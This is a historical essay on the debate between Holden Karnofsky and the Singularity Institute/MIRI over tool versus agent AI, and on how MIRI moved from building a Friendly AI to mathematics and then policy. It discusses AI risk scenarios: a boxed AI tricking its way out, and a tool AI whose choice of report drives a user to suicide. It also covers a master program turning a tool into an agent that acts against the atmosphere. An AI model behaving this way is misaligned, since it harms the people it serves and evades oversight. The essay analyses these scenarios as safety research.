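Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the action and its likely effects to the user, while an agent carries it out. If someone asked for a cure for malaria, a tool AGI would list possible drugs with their predicted effects, and an agent AGI would start making one. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on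 the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could just as easily display its best answers with a score for each.

The institute's writers had discussed "oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky said they usually pictured an agent locked in a box, which might try to trick its way out, or an agent with the goal of being helpful. He meant a program with no goals, and so no motive to deceive anyone. Researchers could also use this tool to study agents safely, by asking it what an agent with a particular goal would do before giving an agent that goal. He thought this would make it unnecessary to develop a theory of Friendliness beforehand, and that the institute was therefore promoting the more dangerous kind of AI by concentrating on agents.

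Karnofsky was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on tool AI. Yudkowsky replied that Good, Vinge and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't thought of it either. He added that many critics had told him the solution was obvious, but each had proposed a different one. This is a fair defence against the charge of negligence, but it doesn't show whether tool AI would work.

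### Yudkowsky's case against tool AI

Yudkowsky began with the calculation itself. Even Google Maps can't check every route, so it uses shortcuts to find a good one. An AGI would face much harder problems. For the Rubik's Cube, researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An AGI that did better than people at this kind of work would have to invent new methods and write its own programs, which would make it much less predictable than a route planner.

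An AGI's explanations might not help people check its advice. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue is a list of billions of positions. If an AGI predicts that a certain stretch of DNA will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to verify this. After a dozen such answers, its users would be taking its advice on faith.

The programmers might respond by telling the AGI to choose reports that leave the user with accurate beliefs. A LessWrong reader showed how this could go wrong. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the AGI replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which makes the prediction true and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Karnofsky would say that a tool isn't trying to bring anything about. But there are countless ways to summarise a complicated plan, so the tool needs some rule for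 choosing one. If that rule takes into account how people will react, the tool has begun to influence them.

Karnofsky then tried to make his idea more exact with AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He suggested keeping its ability to predict and removing its ability to act. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future input, a string of ones and zeros, by combining a vast number of programs. He said nobody would know what those programs represented, so nobody could ask it about malaria. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its programmers had found a way to display its results.

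Yudkowsky preferred to compare an AGI with the winning entry in a competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it had recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its designers had good ways of finding out, though he hadn't checked. Yudkowsky's example was closer to today's neural networks. They can generate fluent English explanations of their reasoning, but researchers often can't tell whether an explanation matches the calculation that produced the answer.

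Finally, Yudkowsky argued that a tool would need much the same experts as an agent. Somebody would have to work out what its equations would make it do, and the institute existed to train such people. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks that an analyst of orange sales couldn't analyse banana sales. This argument supports research on AI safety in general, but it supports the institute's own plan less, since a project to build a tool would have no obvious need for CEV.

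### From tools to agents

Tallinn had found a simpler problem in 2011. Even if the tool was harmless, anyone could turn it into an agent by adding a short "master" program that queried it for what to do and then did it. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends that data.

Karnofsky agreed that this would be dangerous, but he blamed the person who wrote the master program and doubted that someone so reckless would bother with a theory of Friendliness. He expected responsible developers to let a machine act only after they were very confident it was safe. He thought the world would need good security to keep AGI away from reckless people.

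Even careful developers might take this step. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described how he automates his own work. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it has done so reliably for a while, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He had learned from many mistakes how to stop such programs from making a mess, but they still surprised him. Yudkowsky gave similar examples where a person would be too slow to approve each action, including cars that adjust their own brakes and trading programs that buy and sell in microseconds.

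The essayist Gwern Branwen developed this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He gave two reasons to expect companies that built only tools to fall behind those that built agents. He thought customers would pay more for a system that finishes the job than for one that waits for permission. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, try and calculate next will learn more than one that receives a fixed set of data.

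AI companies have since done roughly what Tallinn described. A language model in a chat window is close to Karnofsky's tool, since it gives answers that people can use or ignore. Programmers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model outputs an instruction, such as to edit a file. Another program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which then outputs the next instruction. By 2026 people were giving such agents programming jobs that would take a person hours, often without approving each step.

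Karnofsky was right that software with very general abilities could appear in something like tool form without first rewriting its own source code. Researchers also use it to work on AI safety, as he had hoped. But he was too optimistic about how long developers would keep it as a tool. They let it act because agents were useful, long before they could explain in detail how it made its decisions. His two steps have also become harder to separate, because companies now train models to complete long tasks, and a model may keep habits from that training even when it can no longer act.

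### How many steps does the argument need?

In his third objection, Karnofsky argued that the institute's work would matter only if several uncertain things were all true. AGI would have to arrive in a sudden jump, before more limited programs had transformed the world. It would have to act on its own goals. It would probably have to reach its full power by rewriting its own code, since this was what the institute was studying. And a theory from 2012 would still have to apply. He had told Tallinn that the work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet or even the computer existed. He thought the chance was more than 90% that the distinction between "Friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

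If each of the four steps has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.5^4, or about 6%. But the steps may not be independent. A sudden jump would be more likely if AIs can rewrite their own code, so learning that there had been a jump should make us more confident about the other steps. Suppose that, given a jump, there is an 80% chance that the AGI is an agent, and given both, an 80% chance that it rewrites itself. The chance of the first three steps is then 32%, and with the fourth still at 50%, the chance of all four rises to 16%.

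The theory might also be useful without a jump. If AGI arrives gradually, which has the other 50% chance, and the theory has a 40% chance of helping in that case, this second route adds 20 points:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Chance that the work matters |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent steps | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6% |
| Steps that make one another likelier | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 16% |
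| The same steps, plus a route without a jump | 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 36% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a long list of steps can make almost any forecast look unlikely. Tallinn had used the same method against Karnofsky. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool, *and* that it would have no harmful side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. To be that sure of all three, he would need to be about 99.7% sure of each. Tallinn put the probability of the combination below 10% because it had "too many ANDs", and probably below 1% after considering other evidence.

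Karnofsky replied that this wasn't quite his position. He thought it most likely that narrower AI would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. For instance, a program that was superhuman only at philosophy might quickly redo everything the institute had done. He also thought it quite possible that the whole discussion would look silly in fifty years for reasons nobody could foresee. His belief that the work could become irrelevant in many ways is compatible with the institute's belief that there were many ways for AI to become dangerous.

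Yudkowsky didn't think an artificial philosopher would be easier to build than a Friendly AI. If it were good enough, people could ask it which AI to make, so building it would require solving the problem of Friendly AI first. This is a good answer if the program has to be right about everything, but a less reliable program that only found mistakes in people's arguments could still take research far beyond where it was in 2012.

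Karnofsky also suggested that friendliness might come along with intelligence. Watson's programmers judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so they had no separate test for whether it was on their side. Companies have in fact trained language models partly on what people find helpful. But people can reward only behaviour they see and understand, and that is a shrinking share of what a model does as its tasks get longer and harder.

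Muehlhauser said the case for worrying about AI needed fewer steps than Karnofsky thought: machines would eventually do most intellectual work, they wouldn't necessarily do what people wanted, and research could improve the odds of a good outcome. He said none of this required an AI to become superintelligent overnight. He also described the institute's planned team more broadly than before. It would study which kinds of AI, including tools, were safe, and would keep checking whether new developments had made its work obsolete.

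This is a strong defence of research on AI risk but a weaker one of the plan to build the first AGI. That plan still required the institute to find a team, solve the theory, choose the right goal and finish before everyone else. In his reply, Karnofsky distinguished between building a Friendly AGI, developing a theory for others to use, and reducing the risk from AI in any way that worked. He said the broader the mission, the more impressive the organisation had to be. Donors can judge a group with one narrow task by whether it completes the task, but they mostly have to trust the judgment of a group whose mission is to do whatever helps.

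### The institute's record

Karnofsky didn't think the institute had earned that trust. He liked the staff's honesty and sincerity, and he enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays. But he compared them to essays about what makes a good basketball player, which can be accurate and fun to read without showing that the writer can play. Muehlhauser accepted a good deal of the criticism:

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
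|---|---|
| The institute avoided objective tests of its ability, such as making a successful product | It should test itself where it could, but commercial work would mostly be a distraction |
| Few impressive people had endorsed its specific claims | As far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
| Staff and supporters believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational | They probably were more rational than most people, but they had often overestimated how much |
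| Most of its time went to activities other than AI or Friendliness theory | It had needed to attract donors and recruits before it could form a research team |

Karnofsky doubted that even the institute's famous supporters agreed with it. He had heard Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil speak at the Summit. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the institute for the sake of the conference, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

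He was also bothered by the 2009 theft, which had cost the institute about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. He thought a loss of that size in such a small organisation meant a serious failure in hiring or financial controls. He had seen no satisfactory public account of what had happened or where the case stood.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's reply, someone who had been involved in the decision said that the board had expected criticism for reporting the theft but reported it anyway. The commenter had read that people who steal from charities often steal from several before one is willing to accept the embarrassment of prosecuting. This speaks well of the board's honesty, but it doesn't explain how so much money could be stolen. The institute still had no outside audit in 2012. Muehlhauser said it first had to hire a bookkeeper to put its accounts in order, and he offered to reserve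 donations for an audit if donors asked.

Luke Muehlhauser was harsher about the management than Karnofsky had been. He said the institute had gone for years without a strategic plan, a proper donor database or basic expense tracking, although *Nonprofits for Dummies* covers all three. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He attributed these failings to "a gap in general rationality", because many of the improvements cost very little. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either.

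Several readers defended the institute by saying that small charities often take years to learn such things. One had seen this at two branches of Wikimedia and a music association. Another reader worried that if the institute had ignored well-known advice on running a charity, it might also be ignoring well-known work in AI when it disagreed with the field's experts.

Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for later use. He thought this would do more for the institute's mission than donating to it, because the institute would then have a reason to improve. Muehlhauser replied that the institute was already improving and that withholding money would stop this. He thought the institute would be easier to reform than to replace, since it had donors, experience and a community that a new group would take years to build.

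### Karnofsky's later views and the grants

The two sides kept talking. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser what each staff member was doing. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. The following January, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed how much priority to give to human extinction. Karnofsky preferred to work on global catastrophes in general, and saw no sharp line between those that would kill everyone and those that would not.

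By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. Looking back on the dispute, he wrote that most of the MIRI supporters he had met seemed to rely on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success was enough (Karnofsky 2016). For some time he had taken this to be his main disagreement with them. He had also given weight to how unconcerned most AI experts seemed. He now thought this was weaker evidence than he had assumed, because no established field was really studying the question.

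Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs, made its first grant to MIRI that year, of $500,000, but said it had strong reservations about the research. After consulting technical advisers, it had concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its main research agenda, and that this agenda was less likely to reduce the risk than other work Open Philanthropy could fund. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of this judgment and partly because MIRI had helped draw attention to the problem early on.

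In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A well-regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for dealing with logical uncertainty. Karnofsky had asked for this kind of outside endorsement in 2011. Open Philanthropy still doubted how much the research would help. In 2020 it announced a further $7.7 million over two years, more than four times the institute's revenue in the year Karnofsky advised donors to hold back.

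## How the plan was taken apart, 2011 to the present

MIRI had stopped planning to build the first AGI long before 2020, when Open Philanthropy announced its largest grant to MIRI. MIRI dropped the building stage from its written strategy in 2011, but its researchers kept working on the theory that had to come first, in changing forms, until 2024.

### The purpose on the tax form

American charities state their purpose every year on a tax return called Form 990. Timelines collected the institute's wordings:

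| Returns for | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 to 2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to support research and a community of researchers |
| 2010 to 2012 | To develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support a research community and improve humanity's chance of surviving new technology |
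| From 2013 | To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", by research, publicity, advice and, "as necessary", implementing such an intelligence itself |

In the first two versions, the institute's product is an AI. By 2010 it is mainly a theory, although "particulars" could cover a complete design. The 2013 version allows for someone else to create the AI and has MIRI build one only if necessary, without specifying what would make it necessary. If Yudkowsky was right in 2004 to expect that everyone else would throw together something unfriendly, it was necessary already.

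The clause about building an AI is still in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, which its chief financial officer signed on 7 November 2025. In 2024 MIRI spent about $6.5 million, nearly seven times as much as in 2011. Of this, $5 million went to two programmes that don't involve building an AI: research on how to govern AI, and outreach to the public and policymakers.

The surviving clause is therefore weak evidence of what MIRI intends. In the 2013 text, MIRI promises to advise "researchers, leasers and laypeople", presumably a slip for "leaders", and the same slip appears in the return for 2024. Someone seems to have copied the paragraph from year to year without reading it closely. The earlier wordings may also have lagged behind events, so they date the changes only roughly.

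### The plan of August 2011

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as making sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", which differs from the mission on its tax return for the same year. The institute planned to solve open research problems, gather people and money, and run itself better. Its research strategy begins with stating the problems clearly. The institute would then recruit people to solve them, and would estimate how close AGI was and how an intelligence explosion might happen, but the strategy does not include building an AI.

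In February of that year, Karnofsky had noted that Yudkowsky would attend a conference on AGI at Google to make the contacts he needed for a Friendly AI team "down the line". Under the August plan, an extra $500,000 a year would have paid for two more full-time researchers, a two-week summer course for students at mathematical olympiad level, research prizes, workshops and visiting professors, but not for a Friendly AI team. Without the extra money, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to research. The institute also wanted a line of credit, because it sometimes ran short of cash when it had to pay staff or rent a hall.

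The plan's omission of building a superintelligence doesn't prove that anyone had renounced the goal, because its priorities covered only 2011 and 2012, and an organisation in that position had no reason to schedule the work. But the plan also sets out a permanent mission and "core strategies", where a reader would expect to find the institute's largest ambition. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had included that ambition in his description of the institute's long-term purpose, in the statement that the Foresight Institute published.

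### The strategy review of 2012

In 2012 Muehlhauser was reviewing the institute's options in a series of LessWrong posts, including alternatives to Yudkowsky's private "basement" team. When Wei Dai pressed him on the dangers of open research, Muehlhauser said the series would address them later.

Dai suggested that the institute might decide, after thinking it through, never to try building a Friendly AI with researchers of ordinary human intelligence, a possibility its plans had not allowed for. Vladimir Nesov agreed that this might happen but wanted to put off the decision until they knew more. He also thought somebody might find a definition of human preferences simple enough to program.

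But the delay was a problem, because the institute needed at least a rough idea of whether it would build an AI before it could choose a sensible policy on publishing early theory. If it was likely to build one, publishing could attract the people it needed, which might justify giving rivals some help. If it was never going to build one, publishing would still help rivals, but the institute would lose much of the benefit.

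In practice, the Singularity Institute continued to prepare for a team. In mid-2012, Muehlhauser published his list of the qualities its members would need. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that most of the money from selling the Singularity Summit would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so that it could not be spent on daily operations.

By early 2013, however, Muehlhauser publicly doubted that the institute would lead the field, and he also said he thought complete proofs of Friendliness were impossible. He thought an AGI would need several layers of protection, some technical and some social. He hoped to influence the people who would lead AGI research ten to forty years later, and he expected that most of them would not be the AGI researchers he knew.

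### A new name and a new kind of work

The institute changed its name in January 2013 because it had agreed to do so as part of the sale of the Summit, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) added that researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They had also advised choosing a general name, because an organisation's activities can change. MIRI also said that its mission, which was that of August 2011, had not changed.

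The more important change came in April, when MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had decided this after dozens of hours of discussion and advice from more than twenty outsiders. It now called building a Friendly AI "one promising approach" to reducing the risk, whereas Yudkowsky had treated it as a necessity in 2004.

MIRI gave practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Very few people could do good work on strategy or the philosophical problems, so more money would not buy much more of it. But a mathematician can start on a clearly stated problem without first accepting that AI might kill everyone. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it. A small workshop cost only about $5,000, a third of what the visiting fellows had cost each month in 2011.

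MIRI's first workshop, with four participants, had also gone better than expected. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define which of its own sentences are true. The workshop produced a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences and can describe its own probabilities to any precision short of exact. This result needed no new philosophy and was a step towards an AI that could reason about its own reasoning.

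The method left out the questions that MIRI could not yet turn into mathematics, including how to extrapolate human values, the subject of CEV. MIRI wrote that such problems were so confusing that nobody knew how to state them clearly. It hoped they would become mathematical in time, as the idea of information had when Claude Shannon defined it in 1948. This has happened to enough ideas to make the hope reasonable. But MIRI was now choosing problems partly by how easily it could hand them to a mathematician, and an AI's builders would also need answers to the problems it left out.

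The attempt to gain academic attention partly succeeded. Timelines counted 29 works on Google Scholar from 2013 that mention the institute by its new name, and 128 from 2017. The number then stayed between 127 and 138 a year until 2020. Some of these will be MIRI's own papers, and some mentions may be critical, so the count is only a rough measure of influence.

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued in the same direction. MIRI would spend more on its technical research and leave most outreach and strategy research to Stuart Russell at Berkeley and groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT.

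In a LessWrong discussion some time after the change, Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that MIRI's strategy did not depend on whether it ever built an AI. He doubted that the most likely way to a good outcome involved MIRI, or any organisation descended from it, building most of a Friendly AI. He wanted more research to be available when it became clear that AGI was close, whoever was building it.

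Yudkowsky came to describe MIRI in similar terms. He told Horgan in a 2016 interview that its mission was to do the research that people thirty years later would wish had begun thirty years earlier. He still liked the idea of a secret team. Asked what he would do as king of the world, he imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers could work on AGI without their publications speeding up everyone else, but he saw "roughly zero hope" of it happening.

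### Neural networks and a smaller first AGI

MIRI's mathematical work of 2013 had little to do with neural networks, the kind of AI that was improving. In July 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. A year later it said it would do relatively little work on this agenda, because two of the researchers behind it had left and a third was on leave.

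MIRI was also reducing what it wanted the first AGI to do. In 2016 it paid Yudkowsky to write for Arbital, where he recommended a first AGI that does one limited job. MIRI made a similar idea part of its strategy in a December 2017 fundraising post. Developers would aim for the least capable AGI that could end the danger from other AGI projects, and humanity could then take its time over everything else.

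This version removed the hardest choice from the original plan, since a machine with one job doesn't have to work out what humanity would want if it had grown up farther together. But a careful project still had to build its machine before careless projects built theirs, and the machine still had to be powerful enough to stop them.

The research that MIRI began in 2017 took it closer to designing an AI than it had been for years, because it was looking for an alternative to neural networks. In August 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. MIRI kept most of the work private under its 2018 disclosure rule, so outsiders can't judge how close it came to a design. If the research had succeeded, MIRI would have had its own method for building AI, which is what the Singularity Institute had wanted in 2001.

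In December 2020 MIRI admitted that this research had largely failed and that it needed to change course. Lack of money was not the obstacle, and in May 2021 MIRI announced gifts of cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. MIRI had also been considering leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, but in July 2021 it decided to stay for the time being, partly because it was unsure of its long-term strategy.

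### From research to politics

MIRI made one more attempt to influence how others built AI. In November 2021 it offered $200,000 for a set of interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind each step, and another $1 million for a set ten times the size. Developers could use these to train language models to write out their thoughts, which might make the models easier to understand. The stories took too long to produce, the field moved on, and MIRI closed the project in May 2024.

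By 2022 Yudkowsky expected the whole effort to fail. On 1 April he published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. The date left readers unsure how literally to take it. Two months later he gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin*. One was that nobody knew what was going on inside the enormous tables of numbers that make up a neural network. Another was that a world likely to survive would already have a plan, and he couldn't see one.

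In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted to limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower that limit as algorithms became more efficient. He didn't expect governments to do this, and in 2006 he had considered a ban hopeless.

Part of the explanation is that AI had developed differently than he expected. The leading systems of 2023 needed large buildings full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find far more easily than the everyday computers he had worried about. His earlier argument would still apply if someone found a way to build an AGI on ordinary computers, which is one reason he wanted the limit to keep falling.

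MIRI as a whole followed over the next year. When its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, addressed a US Senate forum in November 2023, his *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still described MIRI as an organisation that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) gave priority to policy and communication. One reader welcomed the change. The reader agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, and concluded that people had to slow the development of more powerful systems. But the reader wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work.

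The earlier race calculation shows why a pessimist about research might turn to politics. A careful team that needed 20 years had a 54% chance of finishing first when its rivals had a 3% chance of success each year. If large companies raised the rivals' yearly chance to 15%, the team's chance would fall to about 4% (0.85^20). Working twice as fast would raise it only to 20% (0.85^10), but a treaty that brought the rivals' yearly chance back down to 3% would restore the original 54%.

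In April 2024 MIRI started a team to study technical questions about regulation, such as how countries could verify that others were keeping an agreement on AI. MIRI's communications strategy, published in May, aimed to convince the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI worldwide. In June the researchers working on the mathematical foundations of AI agents, including Scott Garrabrant, left to continue independently. Their work descended more directly from the problem of goal stability than MIRI's other research did.

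In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AIs by training them and don't design them in detail, so nobody can choose what the resulting machine will want. The "anyone" in the title includes a careful team like the one the Singularity Institute had hoped to assemble. Their claim covers AI built with anything like present methods and understanding, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's decision in late 2002 that nobody should go ahead without knowing that it is safe. He gave up the belief that a small team could gain that knowledge in time.

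### Which causes fit the dates

People have explained the end of the plan by a shortage of recruits, the difficulty of the theory, outside criticism, richer competitors and the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks). All of these were real, but they mattered at different times:

| Proposed cause | Changes it can explain | When MIRI or its staff gave it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
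| Too few recruits | The choice of mathematics in 2013 | At the time |
| Theory harder than expected | Setting aside the philosophical problems in 2013; the change of course in 2020 | At the time, in both cases |
| Outside criticism | Better management from 2011 onwards | In 2012, for management but not for research strategy |
| Richer competitors | The failure to return to the plan after 2014 | Mostly later |
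| Deep learning | The research agendas of 2016 and 2017; the turn to policy in 2024 | Mostly from 2016 onwards |

Karnofsky's public evaluation is the easiest cause to overrate, because it came out in May 2012 and the large changes followed within a year. The strategic plan had already left out the building stage nine months before the evaluation. It had also proposed publishing audited accounts and handing rationality training to another organisation so that the institute could concentrate on research. MIRI attributed the cut in outreach to a business offer. According to the outreach part of its *2013 in Review*, it provisionally decided on the cut in mid-2012, when it began negotiating the sale of the Summit. Karnofsky had put some of his doubts to the staff in February 2011, before they wrote the plan, so he may have influenced it. But none of the reasons MIRI gave in April 2013 refers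 to his objections about tools and agents.

A shortage of recruits plausibly explains the change of strategy in 2013, but not what happened afterwards. Muehlhauser had just described the people he needed and admitted that there might be almost none, and under the new strategy MIRI favoured work that outside mathematicians could do in a week. By 2020 MIRI had full-time researchers and far more money, and it still had not gone back to planning a seed AI.

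Competition from AI companies also came too late to explain the first changes. DeepMind was a startup when the institute wrote its 2011 plan, and Google didn't buy it until 2014. The 2013 strategy mentions no AI company. But by the time MIRI had the money and staff to reconsider, several of the world's largest companies were trying to build AGI, and building it first had become much less realistic.

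Deep learning also fits the dates poorly as a cause. A neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in the autumn of 2012, but the following April MIRI still expected its work to benefit from logic and set theory, and did not mention neural networks. They became a reason to give up the plan only as they improved. Unlike the other causes, they also undermined the institute's assumption that whoever built a mind would write a goal system, even a bad one, and that a theory could tell them how to write a good one. A network that learns its behaviour from examples has no written goal system for the theory to describe.

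The longest-running problem was the difficulty of the theory. In 2011 Yudkowsky couldn't say how a self-modifying AI should trust its own reasoning, in 2013 MIRI couldn't state the problem of human values clearly enough to begin work on it, and by 2020 its most promising line of research had failed. Still, MIRI didn't present the change of 2013 as a retreat from a hard problem. Its staff thought the mathematics was going well at the time, and the pessimism of 2020 and 2022 came later.

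### Had the building begun?

Another view is that the institute never abandoned the building phase because it never started one. Nobody there wrote a seed AI. Flare was a programming language, and OpenCog was Goertzel's project. In the research part of its *2013 in Review*, MIRI estimated that it had published roughly as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all previous years combined, so before then it had barely started on the theory either. Muehlhauser saw the move to full-time research as the long-delayed beginning of the first stage. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, he told supporters that the move had been the goal for about a decade and that it was "a thrill" to have made it.

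This accurately describes how the staff spent their time, but a plan also includes what people intend to do. Donors had given money to an institute that meant to build the first AGI, and some recruits had arranged their lives around that goal. They could reasonably say that the plan had ended when the director no longer expected the institute to try. Oddly, the institute began serious work on the first stage of its plan in 2013, after the last stage had disappeared from its strategy.
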